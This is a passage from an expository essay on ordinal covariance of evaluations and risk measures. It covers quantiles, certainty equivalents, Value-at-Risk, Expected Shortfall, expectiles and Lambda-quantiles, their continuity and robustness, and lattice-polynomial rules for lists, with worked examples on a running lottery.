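Weak continuity is easy to achieve without covariance. Let u be a bounded, continuous, strictly increasing utility function, such as u(x) = x/(36 + |x|), which stays between −1 and 1. By a standard theorem in probability, distributions converge weakly exactly when the mean of every bounded continuous function converges. So if Fₙ converges weakly to F, the expected utilities converge, and so do the certainty equivalents.

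Under this utility, the running lottery has an expected utility of about 0.42 and a certainty equivalent of about 26.1. As the coin's probability of paying 100 rises from 0.49 to 0.50 to 0.51, its certainty equivalent rises from about 20.3 to 20.9 to 21.6, while its median goes from 0 to 100. Each of these certainty equivalents lies strictly between two adjacent possible payouts, so the evaluation isn't ordinally covariant.

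Continuity fails without the bound on utility. A ticket that pays n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise converges weakly to a sure 0, but its mean is 1 for every n. If it pays n² instead, its mean grows without limit. Any utility function without an upper bound has the same problem, since we can always choose a prize large enough to offset its small probability. For example, with square-root utility, a ticket that pays n² with probability 1/n has a certainty equivalent of 1 for every n.

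The mean is continuous under a different distance, the Wasserstein distance. This is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions over all levels, which equals the area between their distribution functions. The means of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance. The ticket that pays n with probability 1/n is at distance 1 from a sure 0 for every n, so it doesn't converge to a sure 0 under this distance.

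| Notion of closeness | Is B(s) near B(t) when s is near t? | Mean continuous? | Certainty equivalent under bounded utility continuous? | Quantiles continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak convergence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Total variation | yes | no | yes | no |
| Wasserstein | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uniform distance of quantile functions | no | yes | yes | yes |

The mean fails weak continuity only because rare payouts can be arbitrarily large. If all payouts lie between 0 and 100, the mean is weakly continuous, because the payout is a bounded continuous function on that range. Quantiles still fail weak continuity there, since the coin that pays 0 or 100 is within the range.

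Averaging quantiles over a range of levels can remove the discontinuity. For the three coins in the table of medians, the average of the quantiles from level 0.25 to level 0.75 is 48, 50 and 52. This average is weakly continuous everywhere, because it leaves out the extreme levels and smooths over any jump at a single level. However, it is not covariant, since 50 lies inside the gap between the coin's two outcomes. Letting the quantile level fall as the outcome rises can also give weak continuity everywhere, but covariance is again lost.

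### Are quantile estimates robust?

In statistics, continuity matters mainly because of its link to robustness, which *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (2016) describes as the insensitivity of a risk estimate to small changes in the data. The paper adopts Frank Hampel's classical definition. An estimator that evaluates the distribution of a sample is qualitatively robust at F if, when the data come from a distribution weakly close to F, the estimates are distributed almost as they would be under F, whatever the sample size. By Hampel's theorem, the estimator is robust at F if the evaluation is weakly continuous there. The converse holds if the estimates are consistent near F, meaning that they converge to the true value as the sample grows.

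Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) brought this idea to finance in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They treat risk measurement as a two-step procedure. A bank first estimates the distribution of its losses, then computes a risk measure from it. The historical procedure uses past observations as the distribution. They find that historical Expected Shortfall is less robust than historical Value-at-Risk.

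The running lottery, bought for 50, shows the difference. The buyer's net gain is −50, −14 or 50. At level 0.5, Value-at-Risk is 14 and Expected Shortfall is 35.6. If a probability of 0.001 moves from the gain of 50 to a loss of 100,000, Value-at-Risk is still 14, but Expected Shortfall rises to about 235.6. A sample of 250 observations from the altered distribution contains the large loss at least once with a probability of about 22%. Each occurrence adds about 800 to the estimated Expected Shortfall, which averages the worst 125 observations. Most samples therefore give an estimate near 35 and some give one above 800, although the two distributions are almost the same.

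Cont and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between robustness and subadditivity, the property that the risk of two combined positions is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose a law-invariant measure is monetary and subadditive, and doubles when the position doubles. If many copies of a bounded position are arranged so that their bad outcomes fall in different states of the world, then by subadditivity their average is no riskier than a single copy. But the average is nearly a sure payment of the mean, so the risk of one copy is at least the mean loss. A loss of n² with probability 1/n therefore has a risk of at least n, although its distribution converges weakly to a sure loss of 0.

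The choice of measure has practical consequences. According to Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, the European insurance rules, Solvency II, use Value-at-Risk, the Swiss Solvency Test uses Expected Shortfall, and Basel IV uses both. Wang's summary of the finding of Cont and colleagues, that Value-at-Risk is robust and Expected Shortfall is not, is too simple in several ways.

Value-at-Risk is robust only where the quantile is unique. In 10,000 tosses of a coin that pays 0 or 100, the sample's left median is 100 with a probability of about 98% if the chance of winning is 0.51, and about 2% if it is 0.49. For any two chances on either side of one half, however close, these probabilities approach 100% and 0% as the sample grows. Every ordinally covariant evaluation is discontinuous somewhere, so covariance can't be what makes an estimate robust. Certainty equivalents with bounded utility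 are weakly continuous at every distribution, so by Hampel's theorem their estimators are robust everywhere.

Second, Cont and colleagues find that the same risk measure can have quite different sensitivities under different estimation procedures. Robustness is therefore a property of the estimation procedure and the risk measure together.

A third objection is to Hampel's definition itself. Weak continuity at F requires an event of very small probability to have almost no effect on the value, however bad the event is. *Law-invariant risk measures* (2014) concludes that qualitative robustness in the classical sense would essentially prevent a risk measure from distinguishing between different tails. But regulators want a risk measure in large part to measure the tail. In the example above, someone who may lose 100,000 is worse off than someone who can't, yet the Value-at-Risk is 14 for both.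 The same objection applies to bounded utility, which limits how much any disaster can count.

In response, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle define degrees of robustness in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012). They strengthen weak convergence by also requiring the mean of |x|ᵖ to converge, for some power p. For p = 1 this is convergence in the Wasserstein distance. With a higher p, fewer distributions count as close, so more risk measures are robust. The index of qualitative robustness of a risk measure is roughly 1 divided by the smallest p for which its estimates are robust. They define this index for law-invariant convex risk measures, which include the subadditive measures described above.

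The index is at most 1 for these measures. The expected loss and Expected Shortfall both have index 1, and the expected loss is at least as robust as any other measure in the class. A measure that adds to the expected loss a penalty based on the p-th power of shortfalls below the mean has index 1/p, which is 1/2 for squared shortfalls. *Law-invariant risk measures* connects this index to how heavy the tails of a position can be before the measure becomes infinite.

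Value-at-Risk isn't convex, so this scale doesn't apply to it. In the coin example, the payouts are bounded, so the mean of |x|ᵖ converges for every p as the chance of winning tends to one half, but the median, which is a Value-at-Risk, still jumps. Expected Shortfall at any fixed level is continuous at every distribution with a finite mean already when p = 1. The choice between them depends on whether one worries more about Value-at-Risk's insensitivity to rare extreme losses or Expected Shortfall's insensitivity to small shifts in probability among moderate ones.

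These results take the position as given. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) studies firms that choose their position to do well on the risk measure, and finds that Value-at-Risk leads to choices that are not robust, while convex risk measures generally lead to robust ones. Suppose a firm sells insurance that earns 10 if no disaster occurs and loses 1,000 if one does, and that the premium is higher for likelier disasters. At level 0.05, Value-at-Risk ignores the disaster as long as its probability is at most 5%, so the firm has reason to choose a disaster with a probability of exactly 5%. Its Value-at-Risk is then −10, the same as for a sure gain of 10. If the true probability is 5.1%, Value-at-Risk is 1,000. Expected Shortfall is 1,000 in both cases. A firm that optimises against a quantile has an incentive to choose a distribution where the quantile jumps, even if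 it is continuous at most distributions.

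## How much of the requirement other risk measures meet

Quantiles commute with every relabelling of outcomes, while most other evaluations commute with only some. To compare evaluations, Bellini and Liebrich define the ordinal covariance group of an evaluation, or covariance group for short, as the set of all relabellings with which it commutes.

The invertible increasing transformations that ρ commutes with form a group. If ρ commutes with f and g, it also commutes with their composition and with the inverse of f. For the inverse, let Y = f⁻¹(X). Then ρ(X) = ρ(f(Y)) = f(ρ(Y)), and applying f⁻¹ to both sides gives f⁻¹(ρ(X)) = ρ(f⁻¹(X)). For example, an evaluation that commutes with doubling also commutes with halving and quadrupling.

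The largest possible group contains every relabelling, and the smallest contains only the identity, which leaves all outcomes unchanged. Given two groups between these extremes, neither need contain the other. The mean's group consists of the affine maps ax + b with a > 0. The standard deviation commutes only with rescalings ax. A sure payment has standard deviation 0 before and after any relabelling g, so covariance requires g(0) = 0, which excludes shifts. For the running lottery, which pays 0, 36 or 100 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the standard deviation is about 39.3. Adding 20 to every payout leaves it at 39.3, but covariance would require 59.3.

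### Certainty equivalents

Let c_u(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) be the certainty equivalent under a strictly increasing continuous utility u. It commutes with f exactly when

u(f(x)) = a·u(x) + b for every x, with a > 0.

By the relabelling identity of the third section, c_u commutes with f if and only if the utility functions u(f(x)) and u(x) give every lottery the same certainty equivalent, which happens only when one is a positive affine function of the other. Bellini and Liebrich prove this directly for exponential utility, and their argument works for any u. Let h(y) = u(f(u⁻¹(y))), so that h maps the utility of x to the utility of f(x). With Y = u(X), the condition that c_u commutes with f becomes E[h(Y)] = h(E[Y]). Applying this equation to payouts with two outcomes shows that the graph of h is a straight line between any two of its points, so h is affine.

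The range of u then determines how many such maps exist, because h must carry that range onto itself:

- If u takes every real value, any increasing affine h will do, and the group has two free parameters. Linear utility gives the affine maps.
- If u is bounded on one side only, a and b determine each other, and the group has one free parameter.
- If u is bounded on both sides, h must be the identity, and so must f.

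Exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−x/100), is bounded above but not below, so b must be 0 for f to cover the whole line. Then f(x) = x − 100·log(a), and the group contains only shifts. Financial mathematicians call the resulting certainty equivalent the entropic risk measure, up to sign. The running lottery's value under this measure is about 37.2. Adding 20 to every payout raises the value to 57.2, as covariance requires. Doubling every payout raises it to only 62.5, whereas covariance requires 74.4.

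The reason is that the 100 in the formula is an amount of money, like the debtor's 30 in the second section. If the doubling is only a change of currency, the 100 should become 200, and the value is then 74.4.

Logarithmic utility applies to positive payouts, and its certainty equivalent is the geometric mean. The condition for commuting with f is log f(x) = a·log x + b, which gives f(x) = c·x^a with c = e^b, so the geometric mean commutes with rescalings and powers. For example, a fair coin that pays 1 or 100 has geometric mean 10, and squaring the payouts to 1 and 10,000 gives 100, the square of 10. The geometric mean does not commute with adding a constant, since adding 1 to both payouts gives √202, about 14.2, instead of 10 + 1 = 11.

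Square-root utility on non-negative payouts commutes with maps of the form (a√x + b)², where b is at least 0. With a = b = 1, the running lottery's payouts become 1, 49 and 121. The expected square root is 6.4, so the certainty equivalent is 40.96. Applying the map to the original certainty equivalent, 29.16, gives the same result, because its square root is 5.4 and (5.4 + 1)² = 40.96.

A certainty equivalent is weakly continuous at every distribution only if its utility is bounded, and then it commutes with no relabelling except the identity. For example, with u(x) = x/(36 + |x|) the running lottery is worth about 26.1, but doubling its payouts raises the value only to about 39.1. Within expected utility, then, an evaluation that is weakly continuous everywhere cannot commute even with a change of currency, unless the utility function changes too. But outside expected utility, the average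 of the quantiles from level 0.25 to level 0.75 is weakly continuous and commutes with every affine map.

### Expected Shortfall and other averages

For gains, Expected Shortfall with its sign reversed is the average of the worst fraction p of outcomes. The worst 40% of the running lottery consists of the outcome 0, with probability 0.3, and a further 0.1 of probability at 36, so the average is 0.1 × 36/0.4 = 9. If we take square roots first, the average is 0.1 × 6/0.4 = 1.5, and squaring it gives 2.25 rather than 9. The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. The lottery ranks above a sure 5 on the original scale, but below it on the square-root scale, where 1.5 is less than √5, about 2.24.

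No nonlinear relabelling avoids this problem. Let ρ be any evaluation that commutes with all shifts and positive rescalings. Fix a probability, and let w be the value of a ticket that pays 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose w lies strictly between 0 and 1. A ticket that pays b with the same probability and a smaller amount a otherwise then has value a + w(b − a). If ρ also commutes with g, then

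g(a + w(b − a)) = g(a) + w(g(b) − g(a)) for all a < b.

Only straight lines satisfy this equation:

1. If g were not straight, it would leave the straight line between two of its points. Suppose it rises above that line, and let c be the leftmost point at which its height above the line is greatest.
2. We can write c as x + w(y − x), with x a little to the left of c and y a little to the right.
3. The height at c is then a weighted average of the heights at x and y. But the height at x is strictly smaller than at c, and the height at y is no larger, so the average is too small.
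4. If g falls below the line instead, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

So if an evaluation commutes with all affine maps and places even one two-outcome ticket strictly between its two payouts, it commutes with no other relabelling. This applies to Expected Shortfall, which values a ticket paying 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise at 0.5 when it averages the worst 40% of outcomes. It also applies to every rule that distorts probabilities and then takes the mean, except quantiles, whose distorted probabilities are always 0 or 1. These rules include spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles with the heaviest weights on the worst outcomes. One example is the mean of the worse of two draws, which is 23.4 for the running lottery.

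The midpoint median falls under the same result, because it gives a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 the value ½. Its covariance group is therefore the same as the mean's, although it violates covariance only for payouts whose left and right medians differ. The group identifies which maps can cause a violation, but not how many payouts are affected or how large the error is. Using the midpoint convention makes almost no difference for income data with a unique median, whereas any progressive tax can break covariance for the mean.

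### Coherent measures and expectiles

A risk measure is coherent if it is monotone and subadditive, changes one for one with added sure amounts, and scales with the size of the position. Subadditivity ensures that pooling risks brings diversification gains, as *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) explains. The conditions on sure amounts and scaling make a coherent measure covariant with affine maps, apart from the sign change between gains and losses. The result on two-outcome tickets shows that the only law-invariant coherent measure with any further covariance is the one that gives the worst possible outcome.

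As the previous section showed, such a measure never values a position above its mean, so a ticket that pays 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise has a value w of at most s. If w is above 0 for some s below 1, only affine maps remain. The other case is that w is 0 for every s below 1. A bounded payout with smallest outcome m then has, for any ε above 0, some chance of being at most m + ε. A ticket that pays m + ε with that chance, and the payout's maximum otherwise, dominates the payout. The ticket's value is m + ε, so the payout's value is at most m + ε for every ε, and therefore equals m.

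Expectiles are a less familiar family of coherent measures, which the economists Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987. The expectile at level τ is the number e that minimises an expected squared error, in which errors where the payout exceeds e have weight τ and errors where it falls short have weight 1 − τ. Equivalently, e satisfies

τ × (average excess over e) = (1 − τ) × (average shortfall below e),

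where both averages count outcomes on the other side as zero. With τ = ½, e is the mean. For the running lottery with τ = 0.25, the solution is e = 27.75. The average excess is 0.4 × 8.25 + 0.3 × 72.25 = 24.975, and the average shortfall is 0.3 × 27.75 = 8.325, exactly a third as much.

According to *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (2016), replacing the square with the absolute value in the expectile's definition gives a quantile. The paper also reports that expectile-based measures are monotone and commute with shifts and positive rescalings at every level, but are coherent at only half of the levels. For gains, these are the levels up to ½. An expectile values every two-outcome ticket at an amount strictly between its payouts, so its covariance group contains only affine maps. The running lottery's 0.25-expectile is 27.75, whose square root is about 5.27, but taking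 square roots of the payouts first gives a 0.25-expectile of 3.375.

Expectiles attract interest because they are also elicitable, which means that some scoring rule has them as its unique best forecast. Analysts can therefore compare two models that forecast expectiles by their average scores. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) presents expectiles as an alternative to Value-at-Risk, which is not coherent, and to Expected Shortfall, which is not elicitable. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) describes them as the only law-invariant coherent measures that are elicitable. Quantiles are also elicitable where they are unique, so a user who needs elicitability can still choose either full covariance or sensitivity to the size of losses. Expectiles depend on the size of losses in money, and any measure that does so cannot commute with every increasing transformation, because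 nonlinear ones change the gaps between outcomes.

### The mode, and a comparison

The minimum and maximum are quantiles at the extreme levels, so for bounded payouts they commute with every relabelling. The mode, or most likely outcome, also commutes with every relabelling if the payout has finitely many outcomes and we break ties by choosing the lowest. The running lottery's mode is 36, and it becomes 6 when we take square roots of the payouts.

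The mode is still a poor guide to value, because it is not monotone. Moving half of the probability at 36 to 37 improves the lottery, but it makes 0 and 100 the most likely outcomes, each with probability 0.3, and the mode drops to 0. The mode also may not commute with a function that merges outcomes. A payout of 0, 36 or 100 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has mode 100. Raising every outcome below 36 to 36 gives 36 a probability of 0.6, so the mode falls to 36, although the function leaves 100 unchanged.

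For continuous distributions, the mode is the peak of the density, and a nonlinear function generally doesn't map the old peak to the new one. A standard normal variable Z has its peak at 0, but e^Z has its peak at about 0.37, not at e⁰ = 1. The peak shifts because the function stretches the scale unevenly, and the density falls more where the stretching is greater.

The table shows which maps commute with each evaluation.

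| Evaluation | Value of the running lottery | Shifts | Rescalings | Nonlinear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, minimum, maximum | 36 (median) | yes | yes | all |
| Mode, finitely many outcomes | 36 | yes | yes | all |
| Midpoint median | 36 | yes | yes | none |
| Mean | 44.4 | yes | yes | none |
| Average of the worst 40% | 9 | yes | yes | none |
| Mean of the worse of two draws | 23.4 | yes | yes | none |
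| Expectile at level 0.25 | 27.75 | yes | yes | none |
| Exponential utility | 37.2 | yes | no | none |
| Logarithmic utility, positive payouts | undefined | no | yes | c·x^a |
| Square-root utility, non-negative payouts | 29.16 | no | yes | (a√x + b)² |
| Bounded utility x/(36 + \|x\|) | 26.1 | no | no | none |
| Standard deviation | 39.3 | no | yes | none |

If money is a ratio scale, as Stevens classified it, the argument from measurement supports only the requirement in the column for rescalings. Most of the evaluations in the table meet that requirement. Exponential and bounded utilities meet it only if their parameters change with the currency.

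### A probability level that depends on the outcome

The mean's covariance group contains only maps whose graphs are straight lines. Lambda-quantiles commute with many nonlinear maps, but usually not with shifts. Marco Frittelli and colleagues introduced them in 2014 under the name Lambda Value at Risk. Lambda-quantiles replace the fixed level of an ordinary quantile with a function Λ(x) between 0 and 1. The left Lambda-quantile is the infimum of the x with F(x) ≥ Λ(x), and the right Lambda-quantile uses F(x) > Λ(x). If Λ is constant, both are ordinary quantiles.

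Bellini and Peri give an example from capital regulation, in which F is the distribution of a bank's losses. The risk manager has a reference amount of capital in mind, say 10 million. Her rule requires capital to cover losses with 99% probability as long as this takes no more than 10 million, and with only 95% probability beyond that:

- If the 99% quantile of losses is 8 million, she sets aside 8 million.
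- If the 95% quantile is 12 million, she sets aside 12 million.
- If the 95% quantile is 7 million and the 99% quantile is 15 million, she sets aside the reference amount of 10 million.

A similar rule for the running lottery might require level 0.8 below 50 and level 0.5 from 50 upwards. The distribution function equals 0.7 between 36 and 100. Since 0.7 is below 0.8 but above 0.5, the Lambda-quantile is 50. This value lies in the gap between 36 and 100, where an ordinally covariant evaluation cannot take a value.

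Bellini and Liebrich show that, for any decreasing Λ, the Lambda-quantile of F is an ordinary quantile of a mixture of F with a fixed distribution, an observation they credit to a 2024 communication by Wang. In the example, the fixed distribution puts all its weight on 50. Suppose ten people vote for an amount, three for 0, four for 36 and three for 100. Three permanent votes for 50 are added, and the winner is the eighth lowest of the 13 votes, which is 50. An amount below 50 can win only if at least eight of the ten people vote for it or less, while an amount of 50 or more needs only five, which matches the levels 0.8 and 0.5. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, when each voter has a favourite amount and likes others less the further they are from it, voting rules of this type are the ones that treat voters equally, are efficient and give nobody a reason to misreport.

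### The covariance group of a Lambda-quantile

Covariance fails because the permanent votes stay at 50 when we transform the ten people's votes. If we take square roots of the ten people's votes, the eighth lowest vote becomes 10. Covariance requires √50, about 7.07, which we would get if we also took square roots of the permanent votes.

In general, the relabelled payout f(X) has the distribution function F(f⁻¹(x)). Writing x = f(y), the condition F(f⁻¹(x)) ≥ Λ(x) becomes F(y) ≥ Λ(f(y)). The Lambda-quantile of f(X) is therefore f applied to the quantile of X for the level function Λ(f(y)). If Λ(f(y)) = Λ(y) for every y, the Lambda-quantile commutes with f. Bellini and Liebrich prove that it commutes with no other relabellings, under mild conditions on Λ. Its covariance group consists exactly of the relabellings that leave Λ unchanged:

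- If Λ is constant, every relabelling qualifies, and we are back at ordinary quantiles.
- If Λ has a single jump at z and is otherwise constant, the group consists of all relabellings that fix z.
- If Λ has several jumps, a relabelling must fix every one of them.
- If Λ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, only the identity qualifies.

In the example with the jump at 50, the map 2x − 50 leaves 50 unchanged. It turns the payouts into −50, 22 and 150, and the Lambda-quantile is still 50. Curved maps that leave 50 unchanged also work.

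If Λ is decreasing, a relabelling f in the group must fix every outcome around which Λ changes. Suppose Λ changes around z but f(z) > z. Then some y slightly below z has f(y) > z. Since Λ(y) = Λ(f(y)) and Λ never rises, Λ is constant from y to f(y), which contradicts the assumption that it changes around z. If f(z) < z, the same argument applies to the inverse of f.

Bellini and Liebrich extend this to every right-continuous Λ with finite total variation. Without that condition, the group can be quite different. For example, if Λ(x) = ½ + ⅓·sin(2πx), the relabellings that preserve Λ are the shifts by whole numbers, so the rule commutes with adding 1 to every payout but not with adding ½.

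For these well-behaved Λ, the outcomes around which Λ changes determine the covariance group. These are the rule's special outcomes, like the debtor's 30 in the second section. Nebel's distinction between order and special levels thus has an exact counterpart among risk measures. Like a quantile, a Lambda-quantile uses only comparisons of higher and lower, but it compares payouts with fixed outcomes as well as with each other. A contract or regulation that marks out an amount gives someone a reason to want a smaller covariance group, but without such a reason the location of Λ's jump is arbitrary.

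### Continuity and locality

Bellini and Peri show that if Λ is decreasing, left Lambda-quantiles are lower semicontinuous and right ones are upper semicontinuous under weak convergence, just as for ordinary quantiles. Bellini and Liebrich give conditions for other level functions. The right Lambda-quantile is upper semicontinuous exactly when Λ(x) is never below the lower limit of Λ(y) as y approaches x from the right, which rules out an upward jump just after x. If Λ is positive and lower semicontinuous from the right, the left Lambda-quantile is lower semicontinuous exactly when Λ is also lower semicontinuous from the left, so Λ must take the lower value at each jump.

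If these conditions hold and Λ is positive, the left Lambda-quantile is weakly continuous everywhere exactly when Λ is strictly decreasing. Wherever Λ is flat, the rule behaves like an ordinary quantile and has the same jumps. Suppose Λ falls linearly from 0.9 at 0 to 0.1 at 100, and keeps falling slowly outside that range. A coin that pays 100 with probability 0.49, 0.50 or 0.51, and 0 otherwise, then has the value 48.75, 50 or 51.25. Its left median jumps from 0 to 100 over the same range of probabilities. But when Λ is strictly decreasing, the covariance group contains only the identity. For example, this rule gives the running lottery the value 36. If the rule commuted with the square root, the lottery with square-root payouts would have the value 6, but its value is 10.

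Lambda-quantiles with a decreasing Λ are also local, meaning that their value depends only on the distribution function near that value. Bellini and Peri prove that every evaluation that is local, monotone and lower semicontinuous, and has constancy, is a left Lambda-quantile with a decreasing Λ. Replacing lower with upper semicontinuity gives the right Lambda-quantiles. Adding covariance with shifts to the four properties forces Λ(x + b) = Λ(x) for every b, so Λ is constant. This explains why the five properties that Fadina and colleagues list as equivalent to their axiom are these four and covariance with shifts. Someone who accepts the four only has to decide whether Λ may vary with the outcome.

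Locality fails if Λ is increasing. Suppose the level is 0.25 for outcomes up to −10 and 0.5 above. The running lottery then has the value 36. Moving probability 0.25 from the outcome 0 to the outcome −20 leaves the distribution function unchanged between 0 and 100, but the function now reaches 0.25 at −20, so the value drops to −20. An ordinary median would stay at 36.

For gains, an increasing Λ expresses the sensible attitude of tolerating less probability of a disaster than of a moderate disappointment. Because locality fails, a distant disaster can affect the reported value. But a small change in the distribution far from that value can also move it a long way, which makes estimation more delicate. According to *Numerical methods for lambda quantiles* (2026), the lowest level of Λ should be above 1/M if M simulated outcomes represent the distribution. Otherwise the worst simulated outcome,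 which has probability 1/M in the sample, can determine the result alone.

### Combining two models

Suppose two analysts give different distribution functions F and G for the same payout. The smallest distribution that dominates both has distribution function min(F(x), G(x)), and the largest distribution that both dominate has max(F(x), G(x)). If the outcomes are losses, the dominating distribution is a cautious way to combine the two models.

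An evaluation is max-stable if the value of the dominating combination is always the larger of the two separate values, and min-stable if the value of the dominated combination is always the smaller. For example, combining the running lottery with a sure 36 gives a dominating distribution that pays 36 with probability 0.7 and 100 with probability 0.3. Its median is 36, as is the median of each original. Its mean is 55.2, but the larger of the two original means is 44.4, so the mean is not max-stable.

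Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance*, prove that lower semicontinuity and both kinds of stability characterise Lambda-quantiles with a decreasing Λ, up to a strictly increasing change of the final score. They assume only that payouts are bounded and that different sure amounts have different values. In risk management, max-stability means that a firm gets the same result whether it merges its models into a cautious one and evaluates that, or evaluates each model and keeps the worst result. This is convenient for a firm with many models, but max-stability is not a neutral requirement, because the mean and Expected Shortfall both lack it.

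The choice of dominance relation matters. Second-order stochastic dominance ranks one distribution above another only if every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser agrees. Chambers, Miller and colleagues report that an earlier characterisation based on max-stability for this relation leads to a version of Expected Shortfall with a benchmark.

### How few transformations are enough

Many evaluations, including the mean and the median, commute with all affine maps. Requiring them to commute with a few kinked functions as well rules out almost all of them. By the theorem of Fadina and colleagues in the previous section, only quantiles commute with both shifts and separate scaling of gains and losses, given uniform continuity.

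A fair coin shows how the kink does its work. Suppose a coin that pays 0 or 100 has the value 50.

1. Subtract 50 from both payouts. The coin pays −50 or 50 and has the value 0.
2. Double the gains and leave the losses alone. This function leaves 0 where it is, so a coin that pays −50 or 100 also has the value 0.
3. Add 50 back. A coin that pays 0 or 150 has the value 50.
4. But multiplying the original payouts by 1.5 gives the same coin, whose value must then be 75.

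The contradiction arises for any starting value strictly between 0 and 100 and any probability of winning, so the value must be one of the two payouts. Liu and colleagues note that functions made of two straight pieces suffice, by the same approximation as in the previous section. Given this kind of continuity, an evaluation that follows every tax schedule with a single threshold therefore meets the whole requirement.

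Chambers and Miller assume commutation only with affine maps, which have no kinks. They show that if a lower semicontinuous evaluation commutes with these maps and is max-stable, a property they call join separability, then it is a left quantile at some level strictly between 0 and 1. In their interpretation, a government sets the threshold for a tax bracket from the distribution of incomes. If the threshold rises after incomes change, join separability implies that the rise is due entirely to the people who became richer, in the sense that undoing everyone else's losses would not raise it further.

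If a rule must commute only with shifts, rather than with all affine maps, and the other conditions stay the same, the result is a larger class called the maximal adjusted quantiles. These rules subtract an adjustment c(α) from the quantile at each level α and report the largest result. The adjustment never falls as α rises, and it becomes infinite at some level below 1, which excludes the highest quantiles. In one of Chambers and Miller's examples, a policymaker bases a tax threshold on the 90th percentile of incomes, but also finds the 80th percentile informative and expects the two to differ by $5,000. She uses the larger of the 90th percentile and the 80th percentile plus $5,000.

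A rule that takes the larger of the 0.6-quantile and the 0.8-quantile minus 50 gives the running lottery a value of 50, since the quantiles are 36 and 100. Adding 20 to every payout raises the value to 70, as covariance requires. Doubling every payout gives the larger of 72 and 150, which is 150 instead of 100, because the handicap of 50 is an amount of money, like the 100 in exponential utility. Covariance with rescalings leaves only quantiles for the same reason. Doubling the payouts has the same effect as halving all the handicaps and then doubling the result, so the rule commutes with doubling only if each finite handicap is 0. The rule then gives the highest quantile whose handicap is finite.

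The only affine maps that commute with an adjusted quantile whose handicaps differ are shifts, but some nonlinear maps may also commute with it. The rule in the example commutes with exactly those relabellings g for which g(x + 50) = g(x) + 50. One of them is x + 5·sin(2πx/50), which bends the scale in a pattern that repeats every 50. If a rule's handicaps differ by amounts that are not whole multiples of a common unit, such as 1 and √2, the pattern would have to repeat at both distances, so the rule commutes only with shifts.

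The same class of rules appears in finance as benchmark-loss Value-at-Risk, as Chambers and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper. Here the handicaps are the largest losses that a regulator accepts at each probability level, and the rule gives the capital a firm must add to bring all its loss quantiles within those limits. A regulator can thus set separate strict limits on losses at the 99% and 95% levels, which it cannot do with a single quantile.

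These rules are max-stable but generally not min-stable. Under the rule with a handicap of 50, the running lottery has the value 50 and a sure 45 has the value 45. The largest distribution that both dominate pays 0, 36 or 45 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Its 0.6-quantile is 36 and its 0.8-quantile is 45, so its value is 36, whereas min-stability would require 45. If min-stability and constancy were added, covariance with shifts would again make Λ constant, and only ordinary quantiles would remain.

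## The same requirement when no probabilities are given

A farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be dry, normal or wet. One crop pays 0, 36 or 100 in these cases, the same payouts as the lottery in the running example. Without probabilities, though, the payouts have no distribution, and so no median in the usual sense.

Without probabilities, we can still evaluate the list (0, 36, 100), whose entries are the payouts in the three states of the world. The entries could also be the welfare of three people or the marks given by three examiners. As before, ordinal covariance requires that if we apply the same relabelling f to every entry, the value of the list is also relabelled by f.

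### Rules for three entries

The mean also fails this test for lists. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, give an example in which a relabelling reverses the order of the means of (3, 5) and (1, 8).

The argument about gaps in the fourth section does not use probabilities, so the value of a list must still be one of its entries. The choice of entry can depend only on the order of the entries, because an increasing transformation can turn any list into any other list with the same order. A rule that picks the second entry of (0, 36, 100) must pick the second entry of every three-entry list that rises from left to right.

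Covariance alone allows the choice of entry to depend on how the entries are ordered. Three entries can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and choosing separately for each order gives 46,656 rules. Most of them are erratic. One is the mode, which can fall when an outcome improves, as the previous section showed.

Marichal and Mesiar report two ways to exclude such rules. We can require small changes in the entries to have small effects on the value, or we can require that raising an entry never lowers the value. Both conditions leave exactly the same rules, the ones we can build from the entries by taking minima and maxima. Mathematicians call them lattice polynomials. For three entries there are 18:

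| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Example | Value of (0, 36, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single entry | 3 | x₁ | 0 |
| The smaller of two | 3 | min(x₂, x₃) | 36 |
| The larger of two | 3 | max(x₁, x₂) | 36 |
| The smallest of all | 1 | min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 0 |
| The largest of all | 1 | max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 100 |
| The median | 1 | the middle value | 36 |
| One entry, capped by the larger of the others | 3 | min(x₃, max(x₁, x₂)) | 36 |
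| One entry, raised to the smaller of the others | 3 | max(x₁, min(x₂, x₃)) | 36 |

The median of three entries is one of these rules because it is the largest of their pairwise minima. For (0, 36, 100), the pairwise minima are 0, 0 and 36, so the median is 36. The number of rules rises to 166 for four entries and 7,579 for five.

Continuity has this effect because a rule's values under neighbouring orders must agree where entries tie. Suppose a rule picks the smallest entry when x₁ < x₂ < x₃ and the largest when x₁ < x₃ < x₂. It gives (0, 36, 37) the value 0 and (0, 37, 36) the value 37. The list (0, 36, 36) is close to both, so the rule must jump near it. Continuity here means that small errors in payouts change the value only slightly, which is also true of ordinary quantiles.

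If the rule must treat all entries equally, so that swapping the dry-year and wet-year payouts never changes the result, only the minimum, the median and the maximum remain. For n entries, equal treatment leaves the n order statistics (the smallest entry, the second smallest and so on). If the rule must also commute with decreasing functions, only the median remains when n is odd, and no rule remains when n is even, for the same reason as with the fair coin in the fourth section. Without equal treatment, rules that always return the same entry, such as the dry-year payout, also commute with decreasing functions.

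### Winning sets and capacities

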